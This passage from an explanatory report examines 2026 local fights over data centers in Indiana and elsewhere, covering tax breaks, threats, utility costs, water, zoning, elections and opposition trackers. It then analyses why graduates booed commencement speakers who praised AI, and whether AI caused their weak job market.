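Another Indianapolis neighborhood had more success against a data center. DC Blox, an Atlanta company, had asked for $113 million in tax breaks for a $2 billion data center campus near Irvington, on the east side. It dropped the request on December 2, leaving the project's future unclear (Fenwick, 2026, *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks*). The elected council had to approve the tax breaks because they would have diverted revenue from a special taxing district, and it appeared ready to reject them.

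The development commission can approve the Metrobloks tax breaks without a council vote. Focal News' *Martindale Brightwood Residents Face Unelected Board in Data Center Tax Fight* (2026) reported that the commission expected to consider them on December 16, after several postponements. Two of the commission's nine seats were vacant. Metrobloks needed four votes, and the mayor's office had appointed four of the seven sitting members, so those four could approve the deal by themselves. In September the commission had approved $240 million in incentives for Sabey.

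Focal News put the value of the Metrobloks package at more than $183 million, over three times the $56 million that Benson and the Business Journal gave. The article is unsigned and does not explain the difference, so the lower figure is safer for now. Refusing the package would make the data center more expensive to build but might not stop it. The court case was also still pending in early December.

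In April, organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councilors who seemed to be defying their constituents on data centers to expect a fight at election time. The next council elections are in 2027. By December, data centers were fueling campaigns against sitting councilors, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

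There is no sign that the shooting changed the project. Gibson kept his position, and the council approved the rezoning roughly when Axios had predicted. Opponents had their one clear success near Irvington, where the council never had to vote.

### Threats and arrests elsewhere

In Michigan, a township treasurer resigned in 2026 after receiving death threats in a data center dispute. Township treasurers there are elected, voting members of the board. These are often part-time posts in places with a few thousand people, where officials have no security staff and their neighbors know where they live. The threats affected local government more directly than the 13 shots in Indianapolis did, since Gibson stayed in office.

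Other officials have had similar experiences, as the Bridging Divides Initiative's count indicated in April. In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described officials facing threats and residents being arrested at public meetings, and connected both to concerns about political violence.

Threats and arrests are very different kinds of evidence, though. A death threat is potentially a crime against an official, but a resident can be arrested at a meeting just for refusing to leave the microphone. Counting the two together would make opponents look more violent whenever police cleared a room.

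American law also separates threats from political opposition. To convict someone of making a threat, prosecutors must show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Booing a councilor or telling him he will lose his seat falls far short of that standard. Arrests at meetings are more often for trespassing or disorderly conduct, neither of which requires a threat. Officials can limit speaking time and remove people who disrupt the proceedings, but they cannot remove someone for opposing a data center.

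Residents have a reasonable complaint about these meetings. A public hearing may be their only chance to speak before officials approve something that will stand near their homes for decades, and each person usually gets a few minutes. In Martindale-Brightwood, people opposed the project for six months, filled the hearing room, heard no explanation from the commissioners who voted against them and then lost their chance of a second hearing. Someone who talks past the limit after all that may be breaking a rule, and police may have lawful grounds to remove them. But the resident can fairly reply that the rule left them no real chance to be heard, and that an arrest punishes dissent. Which side is right depends on what the person did, whether officials warned them first, and whether supporters of the project who ran over time were treated the same way.

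Property damage belongs in a third category. Wrecking equipment on an empty construction site is a crime, but it does not put a family in danger. The shooting at Gibson's home broke a storm door and injured no one, but it was much more serious than vandalism because the shooter fired into a house where Gibson and his son were sleeping.

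## Why are communities fighting data centers, and how often do they win?

Most people who fight a data center object to living near it or paying for it. In *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch reviewed about two years of disputes up to early 2025 and attributed the opposition largely to local concerns such as utility bills, water, noise and property values. Opponents have since stopped or delayed a large share of the projects they organized against, but those projects are a small part of what the industry plans to build.

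### Electricity bills

A data center can change two parts of a household's electricity bill. One is the household's share of the utility's fixed costs, mainly for power plants and wires. The other is the price of the power itself.

Utilities recover fixed costs by spreading them over the electricity they sell. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs. A large data center then buys another 5 billion kilowatt-hours.

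- If the utility spends an extra $300 million a year to serve it, $1.3 billion is spread over 15 billion kilowatt-hours, and everyone's charge falls to about 8.7 cents.
- If the extra cost is $800 million a year, the charge rises to 12 cents.
- If the utility commits to that $800 million and the data center then closes, the remaining customers pay 18 cents.

In this example, other customers benefit as long as the extra cost stays below $500 million. Utilities generally argue from the first case. CenterPoint Energy told commissioners in Warrick County, Indiana, in November that data centers could lower rates (Santini, 2026, *Warrick County Vote On Proposed Data Center Ordinance*). The developer Sabey gave Indianapolis officials an article about PG&E, a California utility, which credited data center growth with helping it cut rates by 11% since 2024. Results at other utilities depend on how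 much spare capacity they have.

In *Data Centers in Indiana and Surrounding States*, Inskeep (2026) warned that utilities will spend billions on new infrastructure, that large users may negotiate deals that leave others with part of the cost, and that customers could end up paying for plants nobody needs. Inskeep is an opponent who works for the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer and environmental group that campaigns on data centers. The last risk is hard to dismiss, because nobody knows how much power data centers will need, and utilities have to order plants well in advance. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that data centers' needs in 2030 could vary by as much as 322 terawatt-hours, around 8% of the electricity the whole country uses in a year, S&P Global reported.

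A contract can remove most of this risk by requiring the data center to pay the full $800 million a year whether or not it uses the power, which keeps everyone else's rate at 10 cents. Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, has asked for something like this, saying companies should "pay their own way", according to The Indiana Citizen. Whether they do depends on the contract's terms, and Inskeep complained that the public sees little of what utilities spend on data centers.

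Contracts protect other customers less well from increases in the price of power. In much of the country, utilities buy electricity in regional markets, where the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the price. When demand grows faster than supply, costlier plants have to run, and the price rises for every buyer, including utilities with no data centers. Studies cited by Fortune (2026) put the increase in wholesale electricity costs at 6% to 29% by 2030. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, since wholesale power is only part of a bill. Even a data center that pays for all its own wires puts upward pressure on prices unless it also brings new generation. Some do, and S&P Global reported that about 55 gigawatts of new capacity on or next to large users' sites was in the early stages of construction in North America.

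The U.S. Department of Energy ordered two Indiana utilities to keep coal units open, citing a surge in demand from AI data centers. One of the units dates from 1966 and belongs to CenterPoint, which says data centers could lower rates. Inskeep said existing customers are paying to keep such plants open.

### Water and noise

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the amount of water a data center needs depends on how it removes that heat. Matt Sandy, the planning director in Kosciusko County, Indiana, described three methods in InkFreeNews' *Kosciusko Officials, Locals, Tech Professionals Weigh In On Data Centers* (2025): electric cooling, a closed loop, and an open system that keeps drawing more water. Residents with wells worry most about open systems, which could lower the water table.

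Estimates of data centers' water use vary widely. Inskeep gave a maximum of 8 million gallons a day on site. A proposed data center in Frankfort, Indiana, might use 1 million, while a local official believed the town's Frito-Lay plant used about 1.5 million, according to Clinton County Today. If the local water supply can support such a plant, a data center that uses less is a weak reason for alarm. But residents can only make that comparison if the developer commits to a cooling system before officials vote.

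Developers usually respond to concerns about water with a closed-loop cooling system, as Metrobloks did in Indianapolis. These systems greatly reduce water use on site but generally take more electricity, and coal, gas and nuclear plants also need cooling water. Construction can use water too. Amazon may pump up to 19 billion gallons out of the ground while building its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, Inskeep said. A data center using 4 million gallons a day, the amount that worried the Snyders in Wolcott, would take 13 years to use that much.

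The noise comes from cooling fans, which run day and night, and from backup diesel generators, which run during tests and power cuts. A large AI data center can have hundreds of generators. In Monrovia, Indiana, the proposed rules for a 390-acre site allowed noise of up to 65 decibels and buildings up to 75 feet tall, according to Indiana Daily Student's *The billion-dollar neighbor coming to Morgan County*. Sixty-five decibels is roughly as loud as a conversation, which is disruptive when it continues outside a bedroom all night. Noise is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because a county can set a limit at the property line and require the machinery to be far from the nearest house.

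### Farmland and secrecy

Developers look for large, flat, cheap sites near transmission lines, and much of that land is farmed. Meta's site in Lebanon, Indiana, covers 1,500 acres and Amazon's in New Carlisle covers 2,000. Spalding's *Commissioners pull the plug on data center rezoning request* reports that Kosciusko County commissioners voted 3-0 against rezoning 550 acres, although the project might have brought the county more than $30 million in tax revenue. A member of the county's planning commission had asked what would happen to the buildings if data centers were obsolete in ten years.

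Developers and their supporters reply that the taxes can pay for local services and that farmers have a right to sell or lease their land. Neighbors answer that their own property is at stake too. John Shanley, a semi-retired homeowner near a proposed campus outside Philadelphia, said losing the equity in his house "would destroy our savings", according to WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia*. His fear is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how data centers affect house prices.

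Residents often learn about a project late and without being told which company is behind it. Developers use code names, shell companies and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), in which officials promise to keep details confidential. In September, *Companies Seek to Hide Indiana Data Center Details with NDAs* (Benson, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) described this practice across Indiana. In Morgan County, commissioners rezoned farmland for an unnamed technology company, and one of them, Don Adams, told residents "you'll just have to trust us", according to WRTV's *Morgan County commissioners approve rezoning more farmland for data center project*.

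Companies have ordinary business reasons for secrecy. Landowners raise their prices when they learn that a rich company needs their fields, and competitors might want the same site. The head of the economic development agency in Grant County, Wisconsin, refused to name the company he had met because he did not want to jeopardize the project (Wisconsin Watch, 2026). Indiana law also lets commissioners meet prospective businesses in private, and Warrick County's commissioners did so in July to discuss "Project Zora" (WNIN, 2026).

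But secrecy can turn a cautious council against a developer. In Washington, Indiana, councilman Darin Lunsford complained that Outrigger Industrial had "not answered anything we've asked them to answer". The council then voted unanimously to end its dealings with the company, according to Indiana Public Media's *Washington city council cancels data center development, will explore moratorium* (2026).

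### Tax breaks and jobs

Indiana exempts data center equipment and the electricity it uses from sales tax for up to 50 years. Inskeep calculated that the exemption on electricity alone could be worth $1.7 billion over 50 years for a 1,000-megawatt data center, or about $34 million a year. Local governments can also waive property taxes on the buildings for up to ten years, and on the computers inside them.

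Supporters say the tax break costs the public nothing if the company would otherwise have built in another state, since Indiana would have collected no tax at all. But Indiana also has cheap land, gas pipelines, fiber-optic cable and transmission lines, so some of the companies would presumably have come anyway, and the state gave up tax it could have collected from them. In 2026 the legislature partly addressed a further complaint from host communities by giving them a share of the sales-tax savings. Franklin County's *Data Center Regulations* (2026), a draft ordinance, already refers to the new law.

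The jobs argument for data centers is strongest during construction. Ryan McRoberts of the electricians' union told Warrick County's commissioners that data centers were "the best way for our kids to get these high-paying jobs" (WNIN). Meta's campus in Lebanon, an investment of more than $10 billion, should employ thousands of construction workers but only several hundred permanent staff, according to Hoodline (2026). Even with 500 permanent staff, that would be at least $20 million per job. Several years of work on a site that size is a real benefit to an electrician, especially if another project follows. But a county that gives up taxes to attract permanent employers gets a poor return unless the remaining tax revenue is large.

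### Wolcott, Indiana

Bart and Amy Snyder learned about the data center after officials had approved it, too late to argue against it at a hearing. Bart Snyder sued and paid for a campaign against three officials who had supported the project.

This was an ordinary election campaign. Indiana has no procedure for recalling local officials, so voters there have to wait until a term ends. White County, which includes Wolcott, held its primary on May 5, days after the New York Times described the Snyders' campaign. White County's *Election Summary Report* (2026) gives the results of three contested Republican primaries for county government:

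- Jim Bolen beat Michael Smolek for a seat on the board of commissioners, with 63% of the vote.
- Craig Stevenson beat James Annis for a county council seat, with 65%.
- Judy Feldbusch beat Raymond Kramer for another council seat by 49 votes.

The Times did not name the three officials, and the county's results do not mark incumbents, so it is unclear whether the Snyders succeeded. Primaries matter a lot there because no Democrat filed for the commissioner's seat, and only 26% of registered voters turned out, so a few hundred motivated people could decide a close race.

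The county had already started to tighten its rules. Town of Chalmers' *Ordinance 2025-18* (2025), a local version of a countywide zoning amendment, proposed wider gaps between data centers and property lines and stricter screening and lighting requirements. For future projects, these changes address some of the neighbors' complaints. They would help the Snyders less, since new zoning rules usually don't apply to projects already approved.

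### Festus, Missouri

Festus is a small city south of St. Louis. On March 30, its council approved an agreement with CRG, a subsidiary of the construction company Clayco, for a $6 billion data center on 360 acres. Earlier that month, Mayor Sam Richards had said he believed opponents were a vocal minority.

Eight days after the vote, all four council members on the ballot lost. None got more than 35%, according to Audacy's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight*. The winners had all campaigned against the data center and for more transparency, NPR Illinois (2026) reported. KCUR's headline, *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026), is true only of the incumbents on the ballot, because the other four of the council's eight seats were not up for election.

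The effect of a single issue on a local election is rarely this clear. The vote came days after the approval, every incumbent who faced voters had supported the project, and the results were not close. Most residents may have said nothing, as Richards claimed, but he misread their silence.

The election did not cancel the agreement. Residents gathered petitions to recall Richards and three of the remaining councilmen, but on June 8 the council voted 4-3 against holding recall elections (Carbery, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). A judge dismissed a lawsuit over the recalls on August 31 (Carbery, *Festus council recall suit dismissed*). Richards said in August that he had no plans to put a moratorium on the council's agenda "at this time".

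Opponents are also suing the city and CRG. According to Particle News, they allege that officials held secret talks, broke the open records law, gave too little notice and engaged in spot zoning (singling out one piece of land for special treatment). Carbery reported in *Data center summary judgment hearing set* that a judge was due to hear arguments on December 10 about whether to decide the case without a trial.

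CRG has moved slowly. By mid-June it had submitted no plans or permit applications, but at the end of the month it showed the council a revised design in a closed meeting. Eight months after the election, the project was still active, but construction had not started.

Similar fights have happened in larger cities. On the same day as the Festus election, voters in Independence, a Kansas City suburb of more than 100,000 people, removed council members who had given tax breaks to a data center planned by Nebius (KBIA, 2026). Indianapolis has had several disputes at once, including the one over Metrobloks.

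### How residents stop a project

The surest way for opponents to stop a data center is to win the rezoning vote. In January, commissioners in Clinton County, Indiana, unanimously refused to rezone about 715 acres, although their own planning commission had recommended the change. They cited the harm to nearby property owners and the developer's unwillingness to negotiate its commitments, according to Clinton County Today's *Commissioners Say ‘No’ to the Rezoning of Land for Data Center* (2026). A court is unlikely to overturn such a refusal if officials followed the rules and gave a land-use reason.

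Officials may approve a data center even when many residents turn out against it. In Henry County, Indiana, commissioner Susan Huhn found that more than 80% of the emails, calls and polls she had received were against a data center. Her two colleagues voted for it, and one of them, Steve Dellinger, said he had heard at least as much support as opposition (Ouellette, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since people choose which official to contact.

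Developers can also avoid the vote opponents are preparing for. For its $4 billion project in Decatur Township, Sabey asked Indianapolis for variances instead of a rezoning, so the local councilor could not bring the decision to the elected council. Pat Andrews, who chairs a neighborhood land-use committee, called this "deliberate" in Indiana Public Media's *Indianapolis approves plan to build $4B data center in Decatur Township* (2026).

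Lawsuits usually challenge how officials made a decision, and a victory often sends the project back for more study. Minnesota's Court of Appeals ruled that Faribault lacked enough information to decide that a data center needed no fuller environmental review, according to MPR News' *Appeals court rules against Faribault* (2026). In Pine Island, also in Minnesota, a judge halted construction until the court could hear a similar case. Neither ruling bans the data center, but the delays cost money and give opponents time to organize. In Saline Township, Michigan, a judge ruled against residents living near a data center, although they could appeal and had a separate claim pending (WXYZ, 2026).

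Moratoriums are a faster way to delay data centers. Wabash County's zoning rules did not mention data centers, so the commissioners passed *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026), which stopped the county from issuing the permits a developer would need until it adopted new rules or 18 months had passed. The county can then ban data centers, restrict them or let them in. Marshall County replaced its two-year moratorium before it expired.

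A moratorium covers only the land a government controls. In June, Boone County, Indiana, stopped new data centers for a year, but Meta's campus in Lebanon was exempt because the city had annexed the site. A promise to reject a data center at one site covers even less. In August, Posey County commissioners told a packed meeting that they would vote against a data center on farmland near Wadesville, but they did not rule out approving one elsewhere in the county, according to *Posey Commissioners say "No" to Potential Data Center* (Gibson, 2026).

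Cassel (2026) reported in *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* that more than half of the state's 92 counties had some form of restriction by October. In July, Inskeep had counted 20 counties with moratoriums or bans. Restrictions did not necessarily double in three months, because Cassel also counted ordinary rules about where a data center can go, and a county with such rules may be preparing to accept one.

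Recalls and elections are slow and uncertain, as they were in Festus, but they can affect officials who have never faced a data center vote. An official who sees a neighboring council lose half its seats may respond to opponents without a petition. *How data centers are defining some local Indiana elections* (Gerber, 2026) reports that before the November elections, some voters in Indiana county races cared only about whether a candidate supported or opposed data centers.

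### Who counts the projects, and how

Most national figures come from two trackers, Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* described 10a Labs as an AI research and red-teaming firm, meaning it tests AI systems by trying to make them fail. Heatmap Pro is a data service connected with the climate publication Heatmap.

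| Period | Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed | Heatmap Pro: canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No separate annual figure | 6 projects |
| 2025 | 48 projects, $156 billion | 25 projects |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion | About 20 projects |
| April–June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | No published figure found |

A May report by Fortune (2026) includes Data Center Watch's 2025 total and the early 2026 cancellations. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives the first-quarter total, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second-quarter total. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) includes Heatmap Pro's earlier figures.

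The two trackers differ mainly because they count different outcomes. Heatmap Pro's figure covers only projects that developers gave up after local opposition, while Data Center Watch's also includes projects that opponents have delayed. If both trackers found the same cancellations in the first quarter, around 55 of Data Center Watch's 75 projects were only delayed. Data Center Watch's first report listed the two groups separately, with $18 billion in projects blocked and $46 billion delayed. Headlines that describe the combined total as "blocked" are therefore wrong, because most of that money was in delayed projects.

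Counts of cancellations also depend on timing and judgment. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) found only four cancellations by February, plus four projects that were unlikely to go ahead. Whoever does the counting must also judge whether opposition was the cause, and developers who withdraw don't always explain why. Outsiders can't easily check Data Center Watch's judgments because it sells its project-level data. It charged $2,500 for one 2025 report. Selling research on opposition also gives it a commercial reason to find a lot of it, though it calls its work objective and nonpartisan.

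Its first-quarter report called the surge "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike". That looks premature, because the next quarter had 40% fewer projects and about half the total value. But the quarter's 45 projects were nearly as many as in all of 2025, so opposition remained far above its earlier level.

The dollar totals also vary much more than the project counts. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 projects accounted for $98 billion, almost two-thirds of that year's total. The average was nearly $5 billion per project, compared with about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A few very large proposals can therefore make opposition seem widespread in a quarter when there was little of it.

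Data Center Watch also reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 at the end of March, across 49 states. A group could be anything from a nonprofit with lawyers to a few neighbors with a Facebook page. Some of the increase may come from better searching, but even if much of it does, many of the groups are new.

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reported that cancellations doubled in the third quarter and $64 billion in planned investment was halted. The dollar figure may not be comparable with the earlier totals, since a halted investment is not necessarily a blocked or delayed project. Still, the report suggests that the decline after March was not the start of a collapse in opposition.

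### What the money means

The value given for a blocked or delayed project is the amount the developer said it would spend, which can be very different from what the country loses. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a blocked one may move elsewhere. When Cassville, Wisconsin, turned against a data center in April, the company was also considering sites in Indiana and North Dakota, and the town's attorney thought that enough inconvenience would send it to one of them. Another community would then get the investment that Cassville lost. If the next town also refused, a tracker could count the same plan twice.

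Some of the money was never certain. The $1.4 billion project in Frankfort depended on finding a company to use the building, and CRG had not named an operator in Festus. Developers often seek permission for more sites than they will build on, because they don't know which will get power first.

Opposition is also only one cause of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) covered a report by the data firm Sightline Climate, which found that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late, partly because of power constraints and shortages of grid equipment. If a developer is waiting for a transformer while neighbors sue, it is hard to tell whether the shortage or the lawsuit delayed the project.

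The national totals look modest beside the industry's plans. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* put planned U.S. construction at 3,146 projects worth about $3 trillion, with work due to start between 2026 and 2030. Data Center Watch's figures for the first half of 2026 amount to about 4% of those projects and 7% of their value. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two different lists and cover six months of opposition but five years of plans. If the pace continued, the share would be much larger by 2030, though many delayed projects would presumably have started by then.

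### How often opponents win

Opponents do much better where they organize. In the second quarter of 2025, they blocked or delayed 66% of the 30 projects that faced organized protest, according to *$98 Billion in Data Centers Blocked in Single Quarter*, a summary of Data Center Watch's findings. This figure counts any delay as a success, and people may be more likely to organize where they think they can win.

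In Indiana, Inskeep counted 57 data center proposals up to late June, of which 18 had been withdrawn or defeated, 7 were operating or under construction and 31 were still pending. (These add up to 56, so one is missing.) Nearly a third had failed, more than twice as many as were operating or under construction. Inskeep later called all 18 "defeated", although some developers may have withdrawn for reasons unrelated to opposition. The ratio could also change as pending projects are resolved, because building a data center takes much longer than rejecting one.

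Local governments are still approving data centers. In June, Jasper County's commissioners unanimously approved a $7 billion Amazon data center in Wheatfield, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Jasper County approves $7B Amazon Web Services data center project* (2026). Wheatfield already has a coal plant, and the local utility is building gas plants there to supply Amazon. People may accept a data center more easily in a town that has had a power plant for decades than in one surrounded by farmland.

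## Why did graduates boo speakers who praised AI?

Most of the graduates who explained the booing to reporters said that AI threatened the careers they had just trained for, and that a graduation was the wrong place to praise it. Reports of the ceremony at the University of Central Florida (UCF) in Orlando support this explanation. At the University of Arizona in Tucson, student groups had already asked people to boo Eric Schmidt over allegations of sexual assault, so the booing there had at least two causes.

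### Gloria Caulfield in Orlando

UCF holds separate ceremonies for its colleges, and more than 10,000 students graduated over two days, according to Mediaite's *College Graduation Speaker Shocked When Students Loudly Boo Her*. On the evening of May 8, Caulfield spoke to graduates in the arts, humanities, communication and media. They were probably one of the least receptive audiences on campus for a speech in favor of AI.

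Her speech began smoothly, according to the student news site Knight News. She talked about famous leaders, discussed Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's career at length, and praised the arts as good for health. Then she said that change could be daunting and that AI was the next industrial revolution. 404 Media described murmurs, a pause and then boos. Caulfield turned around with her hands out and asked what had happened. Someone yelled, "AI sucks!"

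"Only a few years ago, AI was not a factor in our lives," Caulfield said when she tried again, and the graduates cheered. When she added that AI was now in the palm of everyone's hand, they jeered. The cheer shows more clearly than the boos that they were responding to each thing she said about AI, because people who merely disliked her had no reason to applaud.

AI took up only about three minutes of an 11-minute speech, Greenberg reported in Orlando Weekly. Some graduates disliked the rest of it too. Houda Eletr, who booed, called Caulfield a "corporate mouthpiece" and objected to artists and communicators being told about Bezos and Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks. But no report mentions boos during the passage on Bezos. Annoyance at a business speech may have made people more willing to join in, but the remarks on AI triggered the boos. No report mentions a group that planned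 the protest.

### Eric Schmidt in Tucson

The campaign against Schmidt began more than two weeks before he spoke. It centered on a lawsuit that Michelle Ritter, his former girlfriend and business partner, filed in November 2025. Ritter alleges that Schmidt raped her on a yacht off Mexico in 2021 and had sex with her without her consent at the Burning Man festival in 2023, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Schmidt denies the allegations, and his attorney, Patricia Glaser, called them "false and defamatory". In March a Los Angeles judge sent the case to private arbitration without deciding whether the allegations were true.

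Students also cited Schmidt's appearance in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Daily Wildcat, the university's student newspaper, found emails and invitations in the files but could not tell how many events Schmidt had attended. A spokesperson for Schmidt said he had declined a meeting with Epstein and had nothing to do with him.

The students' petition, *Immediate Removal of Eric Schmidt as the UA 2026 Commencement Speaker* (2026), asked the university to replace Schmidt, withhold his honorary degree and cut financial ties with his company. It had more than 1,260 signatures two days before the ceremony. Organizers planned to hand out flyers and asked people to turn their backs on Schmidt "and/or boo", according to the Arizona Daily Star. The university defended the invitation by citing his contributions to technology and science, and gave him the degree.

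But some of the organizers also had objections about AI. Audrey Zelinka of Students for Socialism told the Star that the group disagreed with Google's AI policies and military work before it looked into Schmidt and found the lawsuit.

The University of Arizona's *Thousands celebrate the newest graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement* (2026) confirms that Schmidt spoke on Friday, May 15, but does not mention any booing. The Daily Beast's *Ex-Google CEO Booed at Graduation Amid Sex Pest Allegations* put the speech on Saturday, and SiliconANGLE's *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026) put it on Sunday.

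People booed Schmidt before he reached the lectern, according to PC Gamer's *'I understand that fear'* (2026). The speech transcript, which the university published alongside Garimella's *President's 2026 Commencement Welcome* (2026), also suggests that the crowd was making noise before he mentioned AI. While still talking about the internet, he said that online platforms had given everyone a voice "like you're using now". The campaign over the allegations is the most likely explanation for this early noise.

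The booing got louder when Schmidt turned to AI. PC Gamer described boos erupting when he mentioned that Time magazine had named the architects of AI its person of the year, and more boos when he said AI would touch every profession. The loudest came when he told graduates who were not interested in science that AI was "going to touch everything else as well". Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech* reported that the booing intensified once he compared AI with earlier technologies.

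This timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the speech after the opening was about AI, so someone who came to protest the allegations and kept booing would have booed many lines about AI. But the booing peaked at particular claims about AI and work, which the allegations do not explain. The booing probably started because of the campaign and spread because of AI.

Olivia Malone, a graduate headed to law school, told the Associated Press that everyone sitting near her was yelling "Epstein files!", but her own main complaint was that the speech "felt like the longest Gemini ad ever", a reference to Google's AI model. The Denver Gazette ran the AP's report as *Graduates are booing pep talks on AI at college commencements*.

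Schmidt told the graduates he could hear them, listed their fears about jobs, the climate and politics, and called those fears "rational". He urged them not to treat the future as already decided and to help shape AI. But he also said that social media amplified their fear, and that anyone offered a seat on a rocket ship should get on without asking which seat. That advice conflicts with his call to help shape AI, because anyone who is going to do so has good reason to ask what their role will be.

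### Other speakers that season

On May 9, the day after Caulfield's speech, the record executive Scott Borchetta told graduates at Middle Tennessee State University that AI was "rewriting production as we sit here". When they booed, he answered "Deal with it" and told them to make the tool work for them, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026). Boing Boing's *Another graduation speaker hypes AI to boos* (2026) reported that he also told them what they had learned at the university was "already obsolete". Graduates could resent hearing that at their graduation even if they had no opinion about AI.

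At Marquette University in Milwaukee, students petitioned against Chris Duffey because he promotes AI for the software company Adobe, and some booed when he spoke anyway. The audience at Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, booed because an AI system had read out the wrong names as students crossed the stage. The boos came when the college's president explained that AI had caused the mistake.

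Nvidia's Jensen Huang had a much better reception at Carnegie Mellon University. He spoke for nearly 20 minutes about AI and robotics and received "a few ovations", according to *Commencement x AI, Carnegie Mellon edition* (techyes, 2026), a copy of an item from The Verge. His advice was close to Schmidt's. He told graduates that this was their moment "to help shape what comes next" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2026).

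The obvious difference is the audience. Carnegie Mellon is among the leading American universities for computer science and robotics, and many of its graduates can expect AI to create work for them. Reports also mention no campus campaign around Huang's appearance, and he met students to hear about their research before the ceremony. One speech isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered, but it shows that praise for AI was not enough by itself to make a crowd boo.

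Job prospects don't fully explain the booing. Technology firms recruit heavily at Harvard, yet the comedian Ronny Chieng got loud applause there for telling students to "destroy AI" (General, 2026, *Ronny Chieng says what everyone's thinking about AI at Harvard*). Some of that applause was for a comedian swearing at a formal event. He also made the serious point that the pleasure of a job lies in doing the difficult part yourself. "Why would I want AI to take that away from me?" he asked (The Harvard Gazette, 2026).

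In the New York Post article *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs*, Schlott (2026) counted at least 25 graduating classes that heard a speech about AI that season. The Associated Press named four speakers whom graduates booed for praising AI. These figures don't give a rate of booing, because Schlott's list includes critics of AI such as Chieng, and speeches that pass quietly seldom make national news.

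### What the graduates said

Graduates talked about jobs more than anything else. In News 6's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI* (2026), Madison Fuentes, who had just finished a creative writing degree at UCF, asked, "Why say that in a room full of creatives?" She said students accepted that AI existed but had trouble with losing job opportunities to it. Another UCF graduate, Jason Gansham, told Knight News that his classmates were looking for the entry-level jobs that AI was starting to eliminate.

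Some graduates had wider complaints. Don Strouble, a UCF graduate going into journalism, said business people were trying to "force a state of acceptance" of something that harmed workers, the environment and people living near data centers. Maggie Simmons, who was about to graduate from the University of Denver, told NPR she would have booed too, and mentioned harm to the planet and to minority communities. Both connected data center disputes with their own worries about work, although neither was involved in such a dispute, unlike the residents of Martindale-Brightwood.

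Several graduates were angry about mixed messages from their universities. Malone said that students were discouraged from using AI and penalized when they did, and then had to listen to a speaker champion it. Sami Wargo, who booed Duffey at Marquette, had applied for about 30 jobs without success. Many advertisements asked for people who could "collaborate with AI". She did not know what that meant, and most of her classes had banned AI.

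Critics called the booing hypocritical. AllSides' *College Students 'Boo' Graduation Speeches Mentioning AI* (2026) collected several such articles, including one from Fortune that said 57% of college students used AI tools for coursework every week and 20% every day. Professors in the Fortune article spoke of "cognitive dissonance". But a student can use AI because classmates do, or because an employer will expect it, and still wish that nobody had it. Heavy users may even have more reason to object, since they have a good idea of which junior tasks the software can already do. The charge fits better where students used AI to cheat, though nobody has shown that those students were the ones who booed.

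### Was AI to blame for the job market?

The graduates were right that the job market was bad. The AP reported that unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 had reached its highest level in a dozen years. Cengage, an education technology company, surveyed 1,000 recent graduates in 2025, and 30% said they had found full-time work, down from 41% in 2024.

There is much less evidence that AI was to blame for graduates' trouble finding work. Neither figure measures why employers were not hiring, and the AP's comparison implies that graduates faced similar unemployment around 2014, years before ChatGPT. Fortune reported in May that there was "no widespread proof of AI markedly changing the labor market", although it found anecdotes of lost jobs. Kareen Gill, a recent graduate of American University, told NPR that she had noticed fewer internships and entry-level jobs, such as answering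 phones, because AI was doing the work.

Gill may be right about those jobs, but almost any slowdown in hiring hurts new graduates first, because they are looking for work while older employees already have it. To isolate AI's effect, economists have to compare occupations. If AI is the cause, entry-level hiring should fall most in occupations where software can do the junior tasks, and it should fall more than hiring of experienced workers in the same field. A general slowdown would also reduce entry-level hiring in jobs where AI can do little of the work.

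Company announcements are also inconclusive. Fox Business noted that IBM and Klarna, a payments company, had publicly discussed using AI to reduce some staffing, particularly in administrative and entry-level roles. Such statements show what managers intend or want investors to hear, and a company that needs to cut costs anyway may prefer to credit AI.

So the graduates had good evidence that the job market was hard, though not that AI was the cause. But their fear did not depend on AI having already taken the jobs. They were about 22 and expected to work for decades, and the speakers kept telling them that AI would change every profession, which made it hard for Schmidt to call their fear alarmist.

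### How much can a crowd show?

Nobody counted the people who booed. More than 30,000 people attended in Tucson and about 10,000 received degrees, according to the University of Arizona (2026). Relatives and other guests therefore made up much of the crowd. People close to Schmidt told the New York Post that only a minority had booed and that others had thanked him for coming. They had an interest in saying so, but it could be true, because a few hundred people can fill a stadium with noise. Booing is also easy to join once a neighbor has started.

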